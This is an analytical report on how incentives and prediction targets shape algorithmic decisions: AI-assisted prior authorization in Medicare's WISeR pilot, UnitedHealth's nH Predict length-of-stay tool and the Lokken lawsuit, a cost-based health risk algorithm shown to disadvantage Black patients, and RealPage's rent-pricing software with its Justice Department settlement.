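A clinician must confirm every denial, which makes denials slightly less profitable. If the clinician's time costs $50, the gain from an uncontested denial falls from $1,200 to $1,150. Clinicians have a larger effect when they disagree with the first assessment, which seems to have happened often in Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites Washington Post reporting that about 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after a physician review. On those figures, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first assessment. So physicians can be a real check, although the first assessment must have been rejecting many requests that met the criteria.

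Virtix Health, the review company for Washington state, tells doctors that "technology does not issue denials". EFF objects that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. Those reviewers also work for the company that collects the $1,200.

CMS argues that a single payment per patient and service encourages companies to get the first decision right, since they bear the cost of every resubmission. The single payment does stop a company from collecting again each time it refuses the same request. But it discourages the denials that doctors will contest, which aren't necessarily the wrong ones. A company that has denied a request also loses the $1,200 if it approves a resubmission.

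The limit is also weaker than CMS's summary suggests, because the guide treats a request that arrives more than 120 days after the first decision as a new one for payment purposes. A company that denies a request in January and approves another for the same treatment in June therefore seems to keep its January payment, even though Medicare then pays for the treatment. If the company denies the June request as well, it seems to be eligible for a second payment.

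Recoupment, in which CMS takes back the payment after a successful appeal, depends on people appealing. Suppose doctors and patients contest one in ten wrong denials and win 80% of the time. The chance of reversal is then 8%, and a wrong denial is still worth $1,104 to the company before the cost of handling the dispute. Raising the success rate to 95% would lower this only to $1,086. Getting more people to contest denials could lower it much further, and AI tools that draft appeals might help.

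Recoupment also only returns the company to where it would have been had it approved the request, apart from its costs. If a wrong denial has an 8% chance of being reversed, CMS would need to add a penalty of about $13,800 per reversal to make wrong denials unprofitable. This is why a low rate of appeals matters. A high success rate on appeal shows that the system works for the few who use it, but it doesn't protect anyone else.

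Audits can find wrong denials that nobody contested. If they lower a company's quality score, the financial effect is small, because even the worst score cuts payments by only 10%. A company owed $1,200 for each of 1,000 denials would lose $120,000, which it could recover with 112 more denials at the reduced rate. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot, which is a much more serious threat to a company expecting six years of income. The strength of that threat depends on how many denials CMS audits and how readily it would replace a company that handles a whole state.

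A doctor who submits at least ten requests and gets 90% of them approved becomes exempt from the process for a year or more. Companies may lower that threshold but not raise it. The exemption should spare many patients a wait. But because a company earns nothing from exempt doctors, it also has a small reason to keep a doctor's approval rate just below 90%.

### The first year

The companies' results differ widely. The table combines reported decisions with the problems that CMS raised in letters between January and March 2026. EFF obtained the letters through its lawsuit and published them on 27 October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that the release was over 800 pages long.

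| Company | State | Reported decisions | Problem in CMS's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Health | Texas | 62% approved at first, 84% after physician review | None reported |
| Genzeon | New Jersey | No figure | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Humata Health | Oklahoma | No figure | None reported |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | About 80% approved | Online portal not working by its extended deadline |
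| Virtix Health | Washington | More denied than approved in the first three months | Blank or incomplete letters, questionable denial patterns |
| Zyter | Arizona | No figure | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |

The Ohio figure comes from slides by Innovaccer & Ohio State Medical Association (2026) that cover 45,000 cases since May. Innovaccer also dismissed about 22% of cases for reasons such as the treatment being outside the pilot, so the 80% presumably refers to the rest. Earlier figures for Ohio would mean little, because Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. EFF found that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

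Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, describes the companies' replies to CMS. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. The release contained no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

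Many patients waited for approval. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours for a quarterly spinal injection. In February he arrived to learn that he needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. CMS has said that companies decide within about one to three days. The Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) and other lawmakers' offices objected in a letter to CMS that this seems to leave out the wait for the tracking number doctors need before they can bill.

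The payment rule doesn't reward delay, and slow answers lower a company's quality score. The backlogs look more like the result of a rushed start, since the pilot began six months after CMS announced it. Still, a company that earns nothing from approvals has little reason to hire more reviewers to speed them up. CMS ordered Virtix to produce a corrective plan because it missed deadlines, and the law firm Parker Poe (2026) stresses that the findings did not concern the accuracy of Virtix's AI.

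The first study of WISeR's effect on care appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six states and the rest of the country, before and after the launch. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, steroid injections fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted treatments fell about 20%. Treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

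The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other treatments shrank only from 21% to 18%. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reproduces raw figures showing that injections fell 7% in the pilot states and rose 14% elsewhere, so much of the difference comes from growth outside the pilot states. Some of the difference must also come from requests that doctors never made, for which the companies earn nothing.

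Barnett, who is also a physician, thinks doctors may be adapting quickly. He wants to see whether the extra paperwork is worth "what might be relatively little change in who gets care". The study can't isolate the effect of the payment terms because it compares WISeR with almost no prior authorization.

### The case for the pilot, and the vote to end it

CMS defends WISeR by pointing out that it leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged. On this view, a patient who loses a treatment because of a correct denial was never entitled to have Medicare pay for it. Taxpayers save money, and the patient may avoid a useless procedure that carries risks. A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that the aim was "protecting patients and Medicare dollars".

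Medicare does have a problem with waste. Its spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal inspectors reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. In its notice announcing the pilot, CMS (2025) also cites an earlier prior-authorization scheme for non-emergency ambulance trips, which it found had no adverse effect on quality of care or access to it. This is good evidence for prior authorization in some settings but weaker evidence for WISeR, because Medicare's ordinary contractors reviewed the ambulance requests.

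KFF expected the pilot's first-year effect to be modest. Few people use the treatments, and skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the money spent on them nationally. Spending on skin substitutes rose mainly because of higher prices, which prior authorization can't affect. CMS estimated that a separate nationwide cut in its payment rates for skin substitutes would reduce spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026, far more than WISeR could save in six states. KFF says the pilot's effect could grow if CMS extends it. Planning documents obtained by EFF mention cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions.

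GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. It found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, because the ordinary contractors must follow their decisions. The companies' technology and pay could therefore affect which claims Medicare accepts. GAO did not find that this had happened, and called the eventual effect unclear. The health department replied that the notice was only guidance and that the pilot did not change anyone's rights.

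The finding gave opponents a faster way to get a repeal vote. The Senate rejected repeal 46–50 along party lines in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill in June to cut off WISeR's funding, but it stalled. The pilot continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

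### How many denials were correct

These figures don't measure how often the companies were right. Suppose the Texas company issues final denials for 16 of every 100 requests for the $5,000 treatment. If all 16 fell outside Medicare's criteria, the pilot did what CMS wanted. If eight met the criteria, eight people lost treatment that Medicare should have covered. As long as nobody overturns the denials, Medicare's net saving is 16 × $3,800 = $60,800 in both cases.

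A low approval rate isn't proof of wrongful denials either. Virtix may have refused too much, or it may have received many requests with missing records. A company can properly deny a request for insufficient paperwork even when the patient needs the treatment, so an incomplete file shouldn't be enough to count a denial as "correct". Success rates on appeal are also a poor guide, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The lawmakers cite inspectors' reports on Medicare Advantage in which 75% of appealed denials were overturned, and 95% of those for care after a hospital stay.

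A better test would have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of approvals and denials without knowing what the company had decided. CMS's audits could come close to this. In June the lawmakers complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data, and asked it for appeal and reversal rates in each state and the date of the first public audit.

Even that would leave the effect of the payment rule uncertain. All six companies work under the same 25% rate, yet Texas and Ohio report approving 80% or more of requests, while Washington's company at first denied most of them. Something besides the contract must explain that gap, perhaps staffing, software or the quality of the records. The contract could still have raised denials in all six states. CMS could test this by paying some companies a flat fee per review and comparing their decisions with those of companies that earn a share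 of the savings.

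## What a system is asked to predict: health insurers

A review company paid a flat fee would still have to choose what its software estimates, which developers call the prediction target. No database records how much care a person needs, so developers usually pick something that hospitals and insurers already track, such as spending or days in a nursing facility. Insurers keep those records because they pay the bills. A system trained on them can favour the insurer even if everyone who built it meant well.

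### Cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing help to patients with complex needs, and use software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind at a large academic hospital. The software predicted each patient's medical costs from insurance records, without using race. Patients scoring in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. Cost was a natural target for the buyer, because the hospital's contracts for treating these patients gave it a stake in holding down spending.

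The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, largely because they received less care. When the researchers simulated a programme that treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients' share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

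Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions. One sees her doctors regularly and her care costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off for appointments and her care costs $7,200. Software that ranks patients by predicted cost will rank the second patient lower, even if its predictions are perfect.

What a model predicts affects how many Black patients it ranks as highest-risk. Researchers trained three models on the same records. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 27% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The vendor then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. In the vendor's data on 3.7 million people, the new target removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the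 same score. Counting conditions misses illness in patients who never see a doctor, because they have no diagnoses.

### What nH Predict estimates

The Washington Post identified the vendor as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Another Optum business, naviHealth, uses a program called nH Predict to make forecasts about patients in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who have left hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The program takes no action itself.

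According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool uses data from past stays in skilled nursing facilities to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much function she may regain and what help she will need afterwards, so that staff can arrange home care or safety equipment before she leaves. An early forecast can benefit a patient who would otherwise return to a home she can't get around in.

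But the length of past stays is a poor measure of need. In traditional Medicare, patients start paying a daily share of the bill on day 21, and some presumably leave because of the cost. Others leave because an insurer has stopped paying. A forecast based on past stays estimates how long similar patients stayed, whatever their reasons for leaving. Medicare coverage, however, depends on whether the individual patient needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only a skilled nursing facility can provide.

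### From forecast to limit

The forecast matters much more if managers judge staff by it. According to the health news site STAT's reporting on internal naviHealth documents, the company set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, repeats this reporting in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

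If five patients look alike in the records and need 100 days of care in total, the correct forecast for each is 20 days.

| Patient | Days needed | Stay capped at 20 days | Stay capped at 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| E | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| Average | 20 | 15 | 13.4 |

If managers treat the forecast as a limit, four patients are unaffected and the fifth loses 25 days. The insurer spends a quarter less on the group, entirely by cutting the sickest patient's care. If the developer then retrained the model on the shortened stays, the new forecast could be 15 days, and patient D would lose care too (last column). This retraining is hypothetical for nH Predict, but any developer that trains a model on stays its own customers have cut short risks the same result.

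For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target therefore makes sense only as an average over many patients, where short stays can offset long ones. A coordinator with 50 patients would still struggle to meet it. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, every patient leaves exactly when ready, and individual stays have a standard deviation of 10 days. The coordinator's average then has a standard deviation of 10/√50, or about 1.4 days, while the target allows it to be off by only 0.2 days. She would meet the target by luck about one time in nine. She would need roughly 9,600 patients to be 95% sure of meeting it.

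The target might suit the company as a whole, but a coordinator whose job depends on it will meet or miss it almost by chance unless she changes when patients leave. Patient E's stay could be shortened by the most days. In principle, the target could also push her to lengthen stays that were running short, but the insurer pays for the extra days and has little reason to enforce the target in those cases.

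### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and, according to Potter, paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

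UnitedHealth promises in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" will make decisions about care. The plaintiffs say the company broke this promise by letting nH Predict determine the decisions and by disciplining or dismissing employees who departed from its forecasts. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) lists ten admissions in which coverage ended after eight to 19 days, along with a patient who got no coverage for such care. The short stays could result from treating an average as a limit or from strict human review, and only the forecast for each patient could show which.

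UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. It describes a division of labour between about 2,000 care coordinators and about 122 medical directors. The coordinators, mostly assigned to patients already in a facility, are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals who may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that a stay is still necessary refers the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict.

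The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, though it says the coordinators make the final choice. A forecast can therefore influence who loses coverage without appearing in any denial, because more frequent reviews create more chances for a mistake. Suppose a patient needs six more weeks of care and each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending her coverage. Her risk of wrongly losing coverage is 10% with one review but 47% with six weekly reviews, because she has to pass all of them.

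### The "90% error rate"

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90% error rate, a widely repeated figure. Potter explains that this is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed, and that, according to the plaintiffs, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If 20 of every 10,000 denials were appealed and 18 of those were reversed, the other 9,980 would remain untested. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the untested denials were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. People with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% reversal rate may be too high for the rest, although some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or have no relative to do it for them. The reversal rate also measures decisions about coverage, whereas an error in nH Predict itself would be the number of days by which its prediction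 was wrong.

Potter's figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole give a more useful minimum. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed nearly 10% of all their denials, even though most went unchallenged. This figure covers every insurer and every kind of treatment, so it can't be attributed to nH Predict.

A US Senate investigation from October 2024 gives the plaintiffs better evidence. It found that UnitedHealth denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019, the year it began using naviHealth, and 22.7% in 2022. The timing suggests that naviHealth's software contributed to the rise, but something else probably explains part of it. NaviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the figures include requests for care in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals,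 where UnitedHealth presented evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict.

### What the court will and won't decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The dismissed claims included those under state laws against unfair insurance practices and unfair competition, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*. Tunheim kept two claims, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law adds to contracts. In June 2025, he clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of the policy documents.

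The legal question is therefore who made the decisions, not whether Lokken needed a 20th day of care. UnitedHealth would have broken the promise at issue if software had refused that care, even correctly, but not if a physician had read his file and wrongly refused it.

In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. It required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth also had to produce documents on how much it expected to save on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth, and on its internal AI board's reviews of nH Predict. Some of the records go back to January 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after the tool's introduction.

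But the company doesn't have to hand over the model's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. The court reasoned that this material wasn't relevant to a contract claim, another consequence of the 2025 ruling. The plaintiffs' experts can study what managers wrote about the forecasts, but without the data and code they will find it hard to test how accurate the forecasts are for unusual patients.

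No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise, or whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients. As one measure of damages, the plaintiffs propose the amount members overpaid in premiums for a review process they didn't get. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the company had known about the premium theory since 2023 and had raised this defence far too late. But Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

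In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, issued in May, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the motion to certify the class and told both sides to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates have probably been postponed, because in September she asked the parties to propose extensions, and Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists a further scheduling order on 18 September. The wait is long for people of this age. William Hull, one of the named plaintiffs, died in February 2026, according to his lawyers' filing, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Substitute Parties* (2026).

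Texas attorney general Ken Paxton is separately investigating whether UnitedHealth's denials of care broke state law on deceptive trade practices, according to *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

### Laws that put a clinician in charge

Several states now require by law a version of what UnitedHealth promised. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to decide that care is not medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's history and their doctor's recommendation, and any software used may not rely solely on data about groups. A 2025 Texas law bars reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a denial. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and forbids the director from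 relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

Such a law would probably not have protected Lokken even if Wisconsin had passed one, because the Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. CMS told those plans in 2024 that they may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. This guidance almost directly addresses the allegations about nH Predict, but the word "alone" weakens it, because a reviewer who starts from the forecast can usually find something else in the file to cite.

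A doctor can also sign a denial with very little review. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, the system let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. A rule that only required a doctor to issue each denial would permit this, but California's requirement to consider the patient's history would prevent it if someone checked how long the doctors spent.

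Even careful reviewers may leave much of a model's bias uncorrected. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could decide which patients below the automatic cut-off to enrol. They closed only a small part of the racial gap, far less than a model with a better target would have.

In UnitedHealth's system, it matters which reviewers have to meet the target. The company has offered documents to show that medical directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they deny, unlike the income of the review companies in Medicare's pilot. If so, this is a real safeguard, but coordinators choose which cases the directors see. Suppose 100 patients still qualify for care, and coordinators refer 20 of them to medical directors, who wrongly deny a quarter of those. Five patients lose coverage. If a length-of-stay target leads the coordinators to refer 60, then 15 patients lose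 coverage, even though the directors are just as careful. Each denial would have a physician's name on it and would satisfy a law that regulates only the final decision.

Insurers could reduce this risk by not showing length-of-stay targets to anyone who refers or decides cases, and by having physicians judge a sample of files without seeing the forecast. If those physicians approved care for many patients whom the ordinary process had cut off, the insurer would have reason to suspect the target first.

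UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators can't deny care. The court disagreed and ordered it to produce records going back to November 2017 on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. Those records should show whether the 1% target existed as reported and what happened to people who missed it. Discovery materials will not be publicly available, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, so the public may have to wait for a trial to find out.

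## Pricing software shared by landlords

A tenant who thinks her rent is too high can look for an apartment across the street. This gives her some protection even if her landlord doesn't care about her, as long as the landlord across the street sets rents independently. RealPage, a software company, recommends rents to many landlords who compete with each other. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that its software helped landlords compete less. RealPage has admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on whether it broke the law.

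RealPage sells its pricing software to property owners and the companies that manage buildings for them. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that it covered about 4.2 million apartments in 2023. That was a tenth of all rentals in American metropolitan areas, and over 30% of those in buildings with 20 or more units.

### From lease records to a rent

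According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's three products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, drew on confidential records from competing landlords before the company settled with the department. These records included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy projections, which RealPage pulled from the programs landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. The third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied on figures that landlords entered themselves.

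One model in AIRM predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a building. Two others predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. The software combines these forecasts with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the building, then recommends a rent for each floor plan.

Rules called guardrails could override the result. According to the complaint, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the matching ceiling. When it sued, the Department of Justice reported that a RealPage executive had told a landlord it could use competitors' data to find chances for "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase".

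A manager could review each recommendation or switch on automatic acceptance, which let the software set the rent without anyone's approval. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a White House analysis, repeats the allegation that RealPage pushed customers to switch on automatic acceptance. Anyone who rejected a recommendation in AIRM had to give a "business" reason for each floor plan.

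RealPage also employed pricing advisors, who allegedly obstructed landlords' staff when they tried to refuse a recommendation. Landlords who wanted to use their own advisors had to send them on a multiday certification course, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of recommendations. RealPage replies that customers are free to change or ignore them. A high acceptance rate could also mean that managers found the advice good.

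### Two buildings on one street

Suppose buildings A and B each have 100 apartments, and each occupied apartment costs its landlord $1,000 a month to run. Demand has just fallen, so each landlord can fill only 80 apartments at the current rent of $2,000. Both are considering cutting the rent to $1,900.

These rents and costs are invented, but the tenants' responses roughly match Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates for ten cities. A typical building that cuts its rent by 1% on its own gains about 3% more tenants. If all the professionally managed buildings in the area make the same cut, they gain only about 1.3%, because they mostly stop taking tenants from one another.

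| Decision | Apartments A fills | A's monthly profit | Combined profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold at $2,000 | 80 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Only A cuts | 92 | $82,800 | $155,800 |
| Only B cuts | 73 | $73,000 | $155,800 |
| Both cut | 85 | $76,500 | $153,000 |

Landlord A earns more by cutting its rents whether or not B cuts, and the same is true for B, so landlords who decide independently both cut. Software that maximizes their combined profit would recommend that both keep their rents where they are. A could still gain $2,800 a month by cutting alone, so anything that makes the recommendation tedious to refuse helps keep rents up.

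Holding the rent earns the landlords $7,000 a month more than cutting it. The 160 households already there pay a total of $16,000 a month more than they would after a cut, and ten other households go without apartments they would have rented at $1,900. Neither landlord could hold the rent alone, because tenants would move to the cheaper building.

In the earlier model of buyers and third parties, tenants benefit because a landlord who cuts his rent ignores the loss to a competing landlord. The shared software's recommendation factors in that loss but still leaves out the effect on tenants. The overall result is worse, even though the recommendation reflects more people's interests than an independent landlord's decision would.

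This can happen even if nobody programs the software to maximise combined profit. Suppose a vendor estimates tenants' responses from past months in which A and B changed their rents together. It would find that a 5% cut brings in five more tenants instead of 12, and would wrongly advise each landlord that cutting alone isn't profitable. Calder-Wang and Kim list errors of this kind among the possible causes of coordinated rents, along with deliberate design and algorithms that learn to coordinate. They had no access to RealPage's code and can't say which cause, if any, applies.

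The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that a vendor should want to recommend competitive prices, since inflated ones could put off new customers. The table gives this some support, because a landlord does best by cutting his rent while his neighbour follows the advice. But a vendor that already serves much of a city can keep its customers by making them all more profitable.

### What happened to rents

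Calder-Wang and Kim collected rents and occupancy rates for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used press releases, archived surveys and company profiles to work out which managers had adopted pricing software and when.

In 2009, near the bottom of the recession, buildings with the software charged about 3.8% less than comparable buildings without it. From 2015 to 2018, they charged 2 to 3% more. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software helps landlords respond faster when demand falls, since coordination among landlords would have kept rents up. The higher rents in the later period are harder to interpret, because both coordination and a faster response to rising demand would produce them.

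To distinguish coordination from a faster response to demand, the researchers looked at the share of neighbouring apartments that used the same product. When that share rose by ten percentage points, YieldStar's users charged about 0.4% more and their occupancy fell by about 0.4 percentage points. The effects were larger for LRO. A faster response to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so this pattern suggests coordination, although changes in landlords' costs could also produce it.

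The researchers' most direct test used a model of renters' choices in the ten cities. For 2009 to 2017, rents were more consistent with landlords maximising the joint profit of all users of the same software than with each landlord maximising its own profit. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of rival products. RealPage bought LRO from its main competitor at the end of 2017, and for the next two years the test could not distinguish full coordination from none.

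Coordination added an estimated $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019, or about 1.4%. Across 4.2 million apartments, that comes to roughly $1.3 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion printed in the paper. If all the merged company's customers had coordinated, the increase would have been $53 a month per apartment. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) use the $53 figure in slides published by the Federal Trade Commission, but warn that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

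The White House estimate for 2023 is higher, at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total. The Council of Economic Advisers assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier version of the same study, and calculated how much more they could then charge, so the estimate isn't independent evidence of coordination. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) shows that the council also took its figures for tenants' responses from that version, and the researchers have since revised those figures. The council's data on rents and software use covered whole metropolitan areas, not individual buildings.

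Both estimates may be too low because neither includes the higher rents that other landlords can charge when RealPage's customers raise theirs. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) reports that rent increases appear to fall disproportionately on minority renters, though it treats coordination as an unproven mechanism.

### The case for the software

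RealPage maintains that its use of private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. A statement on its behalf after the settlement, quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), adds that the data included rents "typically lower than advertised rents". This is reasonable, because a landlord who sees only his rivals' advertisements may overestimate what tenants pay.

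In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that coordination can't raise rents much when buildings are nearly full. If B has no vacancies, it can't take in tenants who leave A, so A can raise its rent without B's cooperation. In the example, a fifth of the apartments are empty, but average occupancy in the United States was 94.3% in February 2026. Their argument would help explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small, and would clear RealPage of much of the blame for high rents.

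Doane and colleagues also think that sharing occupancy data can lower rents. A landlord who knows that his rivals have empty apartments may cut his price, and they may cut theirs in response. This argument works if landlords use the data to set their own rents, but it is less convincing when the company that pools the data also recommends the rent. The results come from a theoretical model, and two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

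A middle position is that pooled information changes rents without any collusion. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a method to distinguish rents that better information could explain from rents that landlords could sustain only by punishing anyone who undercut the others.

The software probably became worse for tenants as more landlords joined. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in Seattle in 2009, when few buildings had the software, it lowered rents overall in the buildings that used it. By 2019, they estimate, both coordination among landlords and the software's faster response to demand were pushing rents up.

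### The settlement

The Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. It changes most of the steps between the lease records and the rent.

| Step | Practice alleged in the complaint | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | Competitors' private data | The owner's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Competitors' current private data | Private data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
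| Price limits | Firm floor, loose ceiling | Equal room above and below, set by each landlord |
| Automatic acceptance | Pressure to switch it on | Each landlord sets the conditions |
| Refusals | Advisors and paperwork discouraged them | RealPage may not obstruct refusals or reward acceptance |

RealPage's existing models are not allowed to account for geographic differences within a state, and new ones are not allowed to account for any within the country. One exception is that when a building has too little history, the software can use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area.

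A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months. It can also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, or as few as four if the department decides it is no longer needed. RealPage pays no penalty or damages and admits nothing, according to Real Estate News (2025). The company agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them.

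The department said settling avoided the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the deal "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems too strong, since the terms ban the main form of data sharing described in the complaint. But the company pays nothing for its past conduct, so other vendors have little reason to worry about copying it.

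### Landlords, states and renters

The Department of Justice added six landlords to its lawsuit against RealPage in January 2025. The department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed judgments against Cortland that month, Greystar in August and LivCor in December. Willow Bridge followed in July 2026, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for that company. Cortland's terms go further than RealPage's in one way, by barring Cortland from using competitors' sensitive data to train or run any pricing model, whoever sells it (Department of Justice announcement, January 2025).

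Several states are pursuing their own claims. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage argued the federal settlement had made these claims moot, and that the states asked the court to reject this argument. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and two other landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million.

Renters have recovered more through private lawsuits. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved class settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The class covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants who settled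 deny wrongdoing.

If coordination cost renters $105 million a month for just over seven years, the settlement fund would cover about three and a half months of those losses, before any legal fees. On that estimate, landlords as a group would have profited from coordination even after paying the settlements.

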